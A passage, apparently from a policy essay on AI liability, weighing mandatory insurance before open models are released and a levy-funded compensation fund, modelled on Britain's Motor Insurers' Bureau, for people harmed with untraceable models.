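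To cover open models, a legislature would have to require insurance before a model is uploaded, as Weil proposes. That could block the release of some harmless models, though a threshold could exempt small projects. Foreign laboratories could ignore the requirement unless hosting sites had to check for insurance.

Insurance also fails when nobody can identify the model. The same problem arises when a driver flees a motor accident. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy, compensates people injured by untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI could pay Ruth without proof of which weights her attacker used, though she would still need evidence that AI played a part.

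A levy on large training runs or on companies that host models could finance the fund. It would be easier to collect than a charge on each download, which would not work because copies circulate freely. If every developer paid the same rate, careful ones would subsidise careless ones, and the levy would give nobody a reason to test more thoroughly. The fund could reduce that problem by suing a negligent releaser whenever the evidence later identified one, but the statute would have to prevent the releaser from using its disclaimer against the fund.
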